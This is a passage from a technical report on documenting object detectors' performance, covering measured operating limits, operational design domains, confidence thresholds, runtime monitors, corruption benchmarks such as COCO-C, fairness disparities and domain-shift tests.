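Aviation has a similar division. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist pilots or work alongside them, and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. Under the 2024 guidance, an applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that its data cover them, and verifies that the trained model remains stable under small changes to the input and in adverse conditions. The applicant also proposes the metrics and the required values. The rules for large aeroplanes allow an aircraft system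 to fail catastrophically about once in a billion flight hours, but no test set of labelled images comes close to demonstrating that rate for a detector alone. Designers can use a robustness report to see how far the detector falls short, and they have to rely on other sensors, cross-checks and the crew to make up the difference.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last revised in 2025. It classifies an attack by the stage at which it happens (training or use) and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Attacks on a finished detector through its input images are called "evasion". A "white-box" attacker knows the network's weights, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit images and see the boxes the detector returns. The taxonomy is voluntary, sets no threshold and doesn't require testing. It is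 useful mainly for wording. For example, a report could say "white-box evasion, aimed at making people vanish, with changes of at most 2 on the 0–255 scale", which gives a validator most of a threat model in one line. The same line would fit in a fact sheet or in the instructions that Article 13 requires.

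## Stating the conditions in which a detector works well and badly

IBM's template and Article 13 of the AI Act both require the maker to describe the conditions in which a detector performs poorly, but neither explains how to find those conditions. A useful description states a limit that the buyer can measure and reports the detector's results on both sides of it.

### From a list of factors to a measured limit

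The maker starts by listing everything that varies in use and might affect the detector. Each factor then needs a unit so that its boundary can be tested. For example, the maker should replace "poor light" with a value such as 10 lux, which can be checked with a light meter.

| Factor | A way to measure it | How a user can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Object size | Height in pixels, or share of the image area | Calculate it from the distance and the lens |
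| Angle | Degrees of turn or tilt relative to the camera | Measure how the camera is mounted |
| Occlusion | Share of the object that is visible | Look through sample frames |
| Light | Lux at the scene, or average pixel brightness | Use a light meter or simple software |
| Weather | Visibility in metres, rain in millimetres per hour | Consult local weather records |
| Motion | Length of the blur in pixels | Multiply speed, exposure time and pixels per metre |
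| Sensor | Camera model, lens and resolution | Read the data sheet |
| Compression | JPEG quality or video bit rate | Read the camera settings |
| Background | Type of site, number of objects per image | Compare the site with sample test images |
| Class | List of labels, with a score for each | Read the list |

Next, the maker records these values for every object in the test set and divides the set into slices, which are groups that share one condition. The maker scores each slice separately, at the confidence cut-off that the product will use. For blur, noise and compression, the maker can also degrade clean images in software and plot the score against severity.

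The maker can only draw a boundary after deciding what performance the application needs. Suppose a site camera must find at least 80% of people, and the test set has 200 people in each size range. Recall is 62% for people 20 to 30 pixels tall, 81% for those 30 to 40 pixels tall and 90% for those 40 to 60 pixels tall. A careful maker would set the limit at 40 pixels rather than 30, because with only 200 people a measured 81% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 75% to 86%, which could miss the requirement. A measured 90% is compatible with 85% to 93%, which meets it. The maker would also publish all three results so that a buyer with lower requirements can choose a different limit.

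### Google's cards for two single-shot detectors

Two of Google's model cards show how fully developers state these conditions in practice. *Face Detection* describes a single-shot detector with a small MobileNet backbone. *Object Detection* describes a single-shot detector with a ResNet-101 backbone and more than 550 classes.

| Condition | Face card | Object card |
|---|---|---|
| Small objects | Problems under 10 pixels between the pupils | At least 1% of the image area |
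| Large objects | Problems over 90% of image height or width | No limit given |
| Angle | Problems at pan over 90°, roll or tilt over 45° | "Oblique angles", no number |
| Occlusion | No number | Problems when less than 25% is visible |
| Resolution | No minimum | At least 300,000 pixels recommended |
| Light | No number | No number |
| Blur | No number | No number |
| Adversarial attack | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

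Buyers can use the entries that have numbers to judge whether a detector suits their site without running a test. For example, at a distance of d metres, a camera with a 4:3 picture and a 60-degree horizontal field of view covers an area 1.15d metres wide and 0.87d metres high, or about d² square metres. A standing person fits in a box of roughly 1.7 by 0.6 metres, or about one square metre, and so takes up less than 1% of the image beyond about 10 metres. If the detector works badly on objects that small, a buyer with a 30-metre yard to watch needs a longer lens or another detector.

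Readers cannot make this calculation for light or blur. Google lists both only as factors that "may degrade" performance, which is true of detectors in general.

A numerical limit needs support from test results in the same unit, which the face card doesn't provide. Google warns about distant faces and sets the limit at 10 pixels between the pupils, but it reports recall by the share of the image that a face fills. Recall is lowest (0.91) for faces that fill more than half the image, and it is 0.93 for faces that cover less than 1%. These results don't necessarily contradict the warning, because the under-1% group probably includes faces on both sides of the limit. In a 12-megapixel photograph, a face covering 0.5% of the image is about 245 pixels across, with roughly 100 pixels between the pupils. The group's recall therefore doesn't show whether 10 pixels is the right limit.

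The object card has a different problem. Google reports an mAP of 0.43 on about 40,000 images from Open Images, a public collection, and 0.34 on about 5,000 of its own photographs of consumer products. It is tempting to read the difference of nine points as the cost of a domain shift. But the first test covers more than 500 classes and the second 210, and the detector is much better at some classes than others. On Open Images its AP is above 70% for cars and animals and below 30% for toys, food and some appliances. A set of consumer products may simply contain more of the hard classes, so separating the two explanations would take scores for the same classes on both sets. (The card also gives the number of Open Images classes that the detector recognises as 518 in one place and 547 in another.)

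### The operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving vehicles state conditions more strictly, using an operational design domain (ODD). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a 2026 paper on testing AI systems, quotes the usual definition, which is the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adopted nearly the same wording for machine-learning components in aircraft.

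An operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The maker has to show that the system works in those conditions. In all others, the system shouldn't rely on the detector at all, and a driver, pilot or other sensor has to take over. A caveat such as "fog may reduce accuracy" instead leaves the user to decide what to do in fog.

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) is a standard for writing the ODD of an automated vehicle. It contains a hierarchy of conditions, with separate headings for rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles and illumination. It also gives rules for writing inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements with objective boundaries. For example, a conditional statement might allow driving at night only on lit roads. The standard does not cover test procedures or monitoring. Aviation developers have less guidance. According to *Formulating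 a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the aviation agency makes the ODD central to certification but gives developers no further guidance on defining one, so the paper proposes a table format.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) specifies the operational design domain (ODD) of a detector that finds the runway during landing. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

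These limits describe an aircraft, but a detector receives only pixels, so Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, translate limits of this kind into image properties that a tester can verify in a data set. Dario and colleagues compared the 12,212 training images of LARD, a public runway data set, with the limits on position and angle, and found that only 64% were within them. They couldn't check the limits on weather and light because the synthetic images came with no record of either. Numerical limits can be tested only if the relevant values are recorded when the images are made. The data set's second version, *LARD 2.0* (2026), labels each runway as inside the ODD or an extended one, and the detection score takes both into account.

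An ODD describes the conditions engineers designed a system for, which may differ from those in which its detector works well. Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLOv5 only on images within the ODD's limits on position and angle, then tested it on 2,212 images from inside and outside those limits. It made at least one error on 20% of the images. Calculated from their figures, the rate was 19.6% inside the limits and 22.4% outside, so the boundary barely separated images the detector handled well from those it handled badly. The maker still needs results by slice to check whether the boundary is in the right place.

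### Factors in combination

Results for single factors can hide much worse results for combinations, as with small pedestrians at night. Xue and Kim, in *Granular Analysis of Pretrained Object Detectors*, measured the combination of size and blur in 2022. They took a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO's everyday photographs, ran it on street scenes from a car-mounted camera, and divided the images into those with larger and those with smaller vehicles. Going from the lightest of three levels of blur to the heaviest reduced the score for large vehicles from 0.75 to 0.56, and for small vehicles from 0.60 to 0.19. (Their score is the area under an averaged precision-recall curve and isn't comparable with mAP.)

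Size and blur did not act independently, so testing each alone and multiplying would overestimate the score for small vehicles under heavy blur. Large vehicles kept 74% of their score under heavy blur. If small vehicles had kept the same share of their unblurred score of 0.60, they would have scored about 0.45, but they scored less than half that.

However, testing every combination is infeasible. The ten factors in the first table, at three levels each, make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Testing each on 100 labelled objects would take almost six million objects, many of them in conditions that rarely occur together.

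Software testers have long had this problem and usually settle for covering every pair. The justification is empirical. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), software failures typically involve one or two factors and generally fewer than six. A set of tests that includes every pair of levels at least once is called a covering array, and it can be surprisingly small. Four factors at three levels have 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough:

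| Test | Size | Light | Occlusion | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Day | None | None |
| 2 | Large | Dusk | Partial | Mild |
| 3 | Large | Night | Heavy | Strong |
| 4 | Medium | Day | Partial | Strong |
| 5 | Medium | Dusk | Heavy | None |
| 6 | Medium | Night | None | Mild |
| 7 | Small | Day | Heavy | Mild |
| 8 | Small | Dusk | None | Strong |
| 9 | Small | Night | Partial | None |

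Test 9 combines small objects with night, test 7 combines small objects with heavy occlusion, and test 3 combines night with heavy occlusion. No test combines all three, which is probably the is case that worries a road-safety engineer most. Testers therefore add combinations by hand, choosing those that are common at the intended site or would do the most harm. The rule about pairs also comes from ordinary software, where a test passes or fails, whereas a detector's recall declines gradually, and it is less clear that two factors explain most of the decline.

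Another option is to predict the missing results. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) combines changes to an image, such as blur, scale and contrast. Three changes at six levels each, including zero, give 216 tests, one of which leaves the image unchanged. *TestifAI* runs the 90 tests with one or two changes and trains a small model on the results to estimate the 125 with three. In the paper's experiments, estimates for three and four simultaneous changes had an aggregate error below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network. The experiments used classifiers rather than detectors, though, and a low aggregate error can hide a large error on one combination. For a detector, such estimates seem most useful for deciding which combinations to test properly.

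### The confidence threshold as an operating condition

A detector misses fewer objects at a confidence threshold of 0.3 than at 0.7, but it raises more false alarms. A maker who reports recall without the threshold has therefore left out one of the conditions.

A given threshold also does not mean the same thing for two detectors. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) ran two public detectors on the same 4,306 images and raised an alarm whenever any box's score reached the threshold.

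| Detector | Threshold | Fire or smoke images missed | False alarms on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.5 | 8.4% | 0.9% |

Someone who replaced the second detector with the first and kept the threshold at 0.5 would double the number of missed fires.

Sandireddy's remedy is to start from the miss rate and work back to the threshold. The tester takes n images that contain fire or smoke, sorts them by their highest confidence score, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

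k = α(n + 1), rounded down

and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 199 images and a target of 5%, k is 10. A new image of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions in the ranking, so it falls below the tenth score at most 5% of the time. For the two detectors, this gave typical thresholds of 0.28 and 0.42.

The guarantee applies to the average over all fire and smoke images, not to each subset. At the 5% target, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that contained only smoke, often the first sign of a fire, but lower miss rates on easier images offset this in the average.

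The guarantee also depends on new images resembling the old ones, so it can fail under a domain shift. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a YOLOv8 threshold on daytime driving images in clear weather so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night brought the misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any driver-assistance system to use. No threshold could recover the 11% to 18% of objects that had no matching box at any confidence.

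Confidence scores become unreliable when the images change. A detector is calibrated if, for example, detections with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey, describes how calibration often fails under domain shift, with scores that are too high or too low by amounts that vary with the object's class and size. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each box is real, and in fog 17% of the boxes it rated at about 9% were real. Rewording the prompt is enough to make a text-prompted detector's scores unreliable. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of detectors on farm images, the same object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another.

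Fixing this requires labelled images from the new conditions. A maker can at least publish the threshold, how it was chosen, and the misses and false alarms at that threshold in each slice. A buyer with a few hundred labelled images from their own site can then repeat Sandireddy's calculation.

### Noticing that images have left the stated conditions

Conditions can go outside a detector's documented limits during use, for example when a camera fogs up. Some systems therefore include a monitor, software that checks each image or detection and rejects those that appear unreliable. Dario and colleagues compared three kinds on their runway detector. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the ODD. The second compares four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, with their usual range in the training data. The third compares values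 inside the network with those it produced for correct detections.

A monitor has two error rates, and neither is informative alone, because a monitor that rejects everything catches every error. The table converts the published results into shares of the detector's wrong and right images:

| What the monitor checks | Wrong images caught | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% |
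| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

Rejecting images at random would give equal numbers in the two columns. The first two monitors did little better than that on these images, and only the third was clearly better than chance. Even with all three, the error rate on the accepted images fell only from 20% to about 18%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

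The monitor of image properties had mixed results on corrupted images. Under light noise, it caught every error but rejected almost every image, even though the detector was right on 68% of them. Under one type of moderate blur, the detector failed on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those failures.

Other monitors flag objects from classes the detector was not trained on. An ordinary detector gives a zebra the nearest label it has, such as "horse", often with high confidence. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) measures how far the features inside each box are from those of the known classes. When set to accept 95% of known objects, this monitor also accepted 29% to 44% of unknown objects for a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, and 14% to 24% for one trained on driving images. A monitor using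 only the detector's confidence accepted 72% to 81%.

Monitors, like detectors, need to be tested on each slice of the data, because a single cut-off for all boxes can produce very uneven false alarms. Lee and colleagues found that, on driving images, such a cut-off wrongly rejected none of the known objects in some groups of boxes and 37% in others, depending on the boxes' size and whether they touched the edge of the image. Comparing each box only with others of similar size and position narrowed the range to between 3% and 6%.

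A monitor of this kind examines only the boxes a detector returns, so it can't flag a pedestrian the detector missed. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict from the whole image whether a YOLOv8 detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. They set the monitor to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. On COCO, the detector found 64.3% of people in all images and 84.5% of people in the images the monitor accepted.

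That gain was smaller on unfamiliar images. With the same setting on photographs taken in bad weather, recall rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and the bad-weather photographs, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues give about 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts their own table of results. A buyer relying on the 85% would expect the monitor to catch most missed people in unfamiliar images, but in the ones the monitor accepted, the detector still missed about two in three people on average.

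## Measuring performance on degraded images

The easiest way to test a detector in poor conditions is to degrade existing test images in software and run the detector again, since the labeled boxes usually stay correct. Most published results of this kind come from one benchmark, and its headline figure is of limited use to someone with a particular camera and site.

### The standard corruption test

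*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted the fifteen image corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich to test detectors. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every test image has 75 degraded versions. Applying the corruptions to PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes (a collection of street scenes) produces the test sets Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

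Developers may not train on any of the fifteen corruptions. The benchmark is intended to measure how well a detector works on images damaged in ways that were absent from its training, because nobody can anticipate everything that will happen to a camera. Michaelis and colleagues provide four other corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter, for checks during development.

Two figures summarise the results. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average score over all corruptions and severities, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that this average represents:

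mPC = (1/15) × Σ over corruptions of [(1/5) × Σ over severities of the score]

rPC = mPC / clean score

Here is an invented example with only three corruptions, for a detector with a clean mAP of 40:

| Corruption (illustrative) | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38 | 37 | 35 | 32 | 28 | 34 |
| Motion blur | 34 | 28 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 20 |
| JPEG compression | 36 | 33 | 30 | 22 | 14 | 27 |

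The mPC is (34 + 20 + 27)/3 = 27, and the rPC is 27/40, or 67.5%. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC but also ask for the clean score and the rPC. A detector can have a higher mPC because it does better on clean images, even if it is no less sensitive to corruption. The rPC divides the mPC by the clean score, so it can be higher for a worse detector whose clean score is low.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

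On COCO, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from a clean score of 36.3 to an mPC of 18.2, an rPC of 50.2%. The same design kept 60.4% of its score on PASCAL VOC (80.5 to 48.6) but only 33.4% on Cityscapes (36.4 to 12.2). An rPC therefore describes a detector together with a data set, and a buyer can't assume it holds for another kind of image. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as a reason for the low figure there. The metric may also explain part of the higher figure on PASCAL VOC, because the benchmark uses mAP@50 for that data set and the stricter COCO average for the other two. mAP@50 tolerates inaccurate boxes.

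Replacing ResNet-50 with the largest backbone tested raised the clean score on COCO to 41.3 and the mPC to 23.4. The loss from corruption stayed at about 18 points, but the rPC rose to 57% because that loss was a smaller share of a higher clean score. Cascade R-CNN, which keeps the ResNet-50 backbone but refines its boxes in further stages, reached 40.4 on clean images but had an rPC of only 50%. Later stages can do little to improve detection if corruption has already ruined the features they use.

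More recent COCO-C results come from *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on training for robustness, and *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The last column is the clean score minus the mPC.

| Detector | Clean | mPC | rPC | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (2019 test) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% | 18.1 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade (2019 test) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% | 17.9 |
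| YOLOv5s (2026 test) | 39.8 | 19.9 | 50% | 19.9 |
| YOLOv8s (2026 test) | 46.1 | 25.5 | 55% | 20.6 |
| Plain-DETR on DINOv3 (2026 test) | 65.6 | 54.9 | 84% | 10.7 |

The two small YOLO models, a few years old but still common, lose slightly more points than the best detector of 2019. The DINOv3 detector in the last row is an advance, though its clean score is calculated from two other figures that Chen and colleagues give. Its backbone has 7 billion parameters, and the detector needed 47 GB of memory and almost three seconds of processor time per image on data-centre hardware, so it won't run in a doorbell or a drone. Newer designs of ordinary size are still sensitive to corruption. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) plots steady declines with severity for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer detector RT-DETR, and *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports the same for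 the text-prompted YOLO-World under nearly all corruptions.

Small differences in rPC mean little. *Suppress and Diversify* also tests Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, and its scores of 37.6 and 17.5 give an rPC of 46.5% instead of 50.2%. Random variation in the corruptions has only a slight effect, according to MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, the guide to a widely used test tool. Different trained weights are a more likely cause of the gap, so a report should identify the exact weights file as well as the detector's design.

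### Results by corruption and severity

Even the strongest detector in the table does much worse on blurred images. Chen and colleagues also tested it on COCO-P, a related set of 17 alterations at five severities, where it averaged 59.1, or 90% of its clean score of 65.6. It scored 65.5 in darkness and 64.5 in fog, but only 47.8 under motion blur, 45.7 out of focus and 44.7 under zoom blur. Someone fitting a camera to a forklift truck needs the motion-blur figure, because the average would lead them to expect too much.

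A report should therefore print the curve for each corruption, name the worst corruption, and state the severity at which the detector no longer meets the application's requirements. Suppose an application needs an mAP of at least 30. In the invented table, the detector meets this up to severity 4 in fog, up to severity 3 under JPEG compression and only at severity 1 under motion blur. If the rows for fog and motion blur were swapped, mPC and rPC would stay the same, but the detector would suit buyers who expect motion blur rather than fog.

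A severity level such as "severity 3" is also meaningless without the name of the software. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes an image, using both pixel differences and a learned measure of visible difference. On both measures, level 1 Gaussian blur in the standard corruption software does about as much damage as level 3 Gaussian blur in a package from image-quality research. Level 1 in the image-quality package leaves the picture unchanged.

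Elastic transform, one of the fifteen standard corruptions, stretches and bends the image. It has two faults of its own: by the same two measures, it does more damage at level 2 than at level 5, and it moves the objects without moving the correct boxes. A detector can therefore be penalized for locating an object accurately. A careful tester would report the mPC with and without this corruption.

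Image-quality measurements cannot replace running the detector. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels and does drastic harm. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests detectors that look for missing people in drone images. At the highest severity, its artificial smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, yet a YOLOv11 detector found 39% of people through the smoke and 6% through the dust.

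*AegisBench* is also a good model for stating severity in physical units. Its three levels of low light correspond to losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 photographic stops. Each stop halves the light, so the darkest level leaves about 1/22 of it, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to dim dusk. At that level, all three detectors they tested detected no people in either of two data sets. On one of them, the same detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain.

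This seems to contradict the DINOv3 result, where darkness barely reduced performance. The detectors and object sizes differ, but the two tests may also use different kinds of dark images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani reduce the amount of light and add the grain that a real sensor produces in low light. Merely dimming a daylight photograph leaves a much cleaner picture.

They also set each detector's confidence threshold once, on clean images, and kept it for every condition. An operator in the field can't retune the threshold for each patch of smoke, so retuning it during the test would overstate the detector's performance. If the detector misses people at dusk, the operator sees a frame without boxes and can't tell it from one with nobody in it.

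### Searching for the first failure

Testing at five fixed levels shows only that a detector worked at one level and failed at the next. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, look for the point of failure. They took 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, and added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness in steps of 2.5% from 0 to 100%. For each image, they recorded the lowest intensity at which the detector's predicted class changed or its box moved too far, compared with its output on the clean image. The average over all images is the detector's score for that condition.

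They tried every step in turn because they did not want to assume that a detector that fails at 40% fog also fails at every higher level. A binary search would be faster, but it works only if that assumption holds.

Averaged over the seven conditions, scores for the four models ran from 39.6% to 71.9%. The figures below are the mean intensity at first failure for two of them, with the standard deviation across images in brackets:

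| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% (18.4) | 61.1% (27.5) |
| Rain | 62.1% (20.4) | 40.2% (23.9) |
| Snow | 36.5% (17.8) | 15.1% (17.7) |
| Darkness | 98.8% (1.5) | 90.5% (24.2) |

Pettersen and Zhu treat the 70% for fog as a safety limit, above which relying on Faster R-CNN would be dangerous. That limit is too high because 70% is an average, and many images fail well below it. If the failure points follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18.4, half the images fail before 70% fog, and 5% fail before 70 − 1.645 × 18.4, or about 40%. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that a safe limit may have to take the standard deviation into account. A report that uses this method should give the intensity at which the first 5% of images fail.

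The percentages are also simulator settings, not physical measurements such as metres of visibility or millimetres of rain, and the simulator's effects don't increase evenly with them. With snow, all the models' confidence dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% and then recovered as the snow got heavier. With rain, it fell in sudden steps at about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the simulator, since every model was affected at once. They also followed only the best-recognised object in each image, so their test would not have penalised a detector that still found the nearest car but missed the cyclist behind it.

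Still, the method shows how bad the weather can get before the detector stops working, which a site manager would want to know. With a fog simulator calibrated in metres, this limit could be added directly to a list of operating conditions.

### Whether corruption affects some people more

Performance can also drop more for some people in the pictures than the average shows. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested face detectors sold by Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic ones. They applied the 75 standard degradations to 66,662 photographs from four collections, producing about 5 million images that cost $17,508 to process.

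The photographs had no labelled face boxes, so Dooley and colleagues treated each detector's output on the clean photograph as correct and measured how far its output on the degraded version differed. All six detectors were less stable on the oldest people than on the middle-aged in every comparison. In the one collection with skin-type labels, all six were less stable on darker skin. Five of the six were less stable on dimly lit faces. In 19 of 24 combinations of detector and collection, detection was less stable on faces that reviewers judged masculine than on those they judged feminine. This surprised the researchers because earlier audits of face recognition had found the opposite. They suspect that hair and head size play a part but couldn't test this. The disparities between groups were no smaller for the commercial detectors than for the academic ones, whose developers had made no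 attempt at fairness.

Using the detector's clean output as the right answer isolates the effect of corruption, but it excludes any face the detector missed in the clean photograph. If a detector misses more dark-skinned faces on clean images, the measured gap covers only the additional harm from corruption. An evaluator with hand-drawn boxes can avoid this by reporting recall for each group on both clean and corrupted images, at the threshold used in practice.

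### Training on altered images

Michaelis and colleagues tried one remedy. A program repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which keeps the outlines of objects and replaces their surface texture. Earlier work on classifiers had suggested that such images push a network to rely on shape, which survives corruption better than texture does. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, the results were:

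| Training images | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Repainted versions only | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |

The detector trained only on repainted images has the best rPC of the three but performs worst on both clean and corrupted images, so nobody should publish rPC alone. Training on the mixture raised mPC by 2.2 points and lowered clean performance by 1.7 points. The tradeoff was much better on Cityscapes, where mPC rose from 12.2 to 17.2 and clean performance fell by 0.1.

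The fifteen corruptions don't include paintings, so the benchmark is still a fair test of unfamiliar damage. Training on the corruptions would also raise the scores, but a high score in fog would then show only that the detector had learned to handle that kind of fog. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on one distortion does little to improve performance on others.

Training on artificially degraded images may even make a detector less robust to a condition it was trained on. In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested a racing team's traffic-cone detector before and after training on artificial versions of their seven conditions. The average intensity at which the detector first failed rose from 83.9% to 89.6%, and for sun flare it rose from 65% to 92.5%. For snow, one of the seven conditions, it fell from 72.4% to 69.7% at best. Further rounds of training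 brought no overall gain.

A report therefore has to list the alterations used in training and mark the test rows they overlap with. The overlap is often accidental, which makes it harder to find. For example, the usual training recipe for SSD includes random colour distortions, which are close to the benchmark's brightness and contrast corruptions. A full list is hardly possible for DINOv3, which was pre-trained on 1.7 billion images. Some of those images must have been foggy or blurred, and the model's excellent scores may partly reflect that.

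### Whether artificial weather predicts real weather

Michaelis and colleagues offered evidence from two further data sets. One of them, Foggy Cityscapes, adds simulated fog to the Cityscapes street scenes at three densities, with visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres (visibility is roughly 3 divided by the fog's attenuation coefficient). Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 in clear air and 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 in the three fogs. A user can compare this severity curve with a weather report, but the fog in the test is still artificial.

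BDD100K is a collection of driving videos recorded in real weather. A Faster R-CNN trained on its clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. One trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, so the small drop in rain is weak evidence that the detector can handle rainfall. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* concludes that robustness to artificial corruption and robustness to natural corruption are connected, because adding repainted images to the training data also raised the scores in real rain, snow and darkness, by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 points. These gains are small and come from one type of detector, so they give little support for using artificial corruption to predict how much performance a detector will lose in real conditions.

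A larger comparison, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), covers segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. It correlates their scores on artificial corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a set of real driving images in bad conditions. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. A correlation of 0.35 means that results in artificial fog account for about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Averaged over all corruptions, the artificial scores did track the real ones closely. This reasonably supports the paper's case for using them to rank models, but it doesn't show how many pedestrians a detector will miss in fog.

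Improvements carry over from artificial corruption to real conditions less reliably than rankings do. The training method in *Suppress and Diversify* raised the scores of six segmentation models by an average of 4 points on artificially corrupted street scenes, but by less than 1 point on ACDC, which contains real scenes. The strongest model gained 6.3 points on the corrupted scenes and lost 0.2 on ACDC. The method's gains carried over better in detection, where Faster R-CNN gained 0.7 points on COCO-C, 1.6 on real rainy nights and 0.4 on real rainy dusks.

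In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, artificial darkness correctly predicted that detectors would fail on real night images, but it overstated the benefit of training on darkened images. On 300 real night images from drones, the detectors found only 2 of 759 people. Training them on milder artificial darkness recovered between 6 and 19 percentage points of recall at the most severe artificial level but did not help on the real night images. Training on artificial fog alone was also not enough to prepare a detector for real fog in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), though using it before training on real fog added up to 1.2 points of mAP.

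Artificial corruption is good for finding weaknesses and comparing candidates, but a maker who wants to state how much performance drops also needs real images. Public sets of these are small. Foggy Driving has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. If each contained one pedestrian and a detector found half of them, the true rate could lie between about 40% and 60%, too wide a range to separate most detectors on the market. A few hundred labelled frames from the buyer's own camera in bad conditions would be more useful.

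## Measuring performance on images from a different source

A domain-shift test runs one detector on images from its usual source and on images from a different source, then compares the scores. A buyer can run a small version with a few hundred labelled frames from their own camera. The difference in scores is harder to interpret than to measure, because it can come from unfamiliar images, mismatched labels, or a more difficult set of images.

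### Building the test

The public test set COCO-O illustrates most of the steps. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 images with 26,624 labelled objects so that anyone can compare a detector's score on them with its score on ordinary COCO photographs.

The tester first chooses the target domain. Mao and colleagues chose six, in order of decreasing visual detail: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as origami and toys, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. That range suits a general comparison of detectors. A company testing its own product should instead use images from the places where customers will use it, and record how they differ from the training images. If the company also wants to know why performance dropped, the target images should differ from the training images in only one respect. For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) searched the web for unusual examples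 of ten kinds of object and discarded any image that was unusual in more than one way, for example in both texture and weather.

Web searches also introduce bias. Mao and colleagues found that searching for "cartoon + dog" mostly returns images of a single dog in the middle, which is easy to locate, so they added searches such as "cartoon + dog + car". COCO-O still has about 5% more single-object images than COCO, but removing some of them barely changed the scores of two older detectors.

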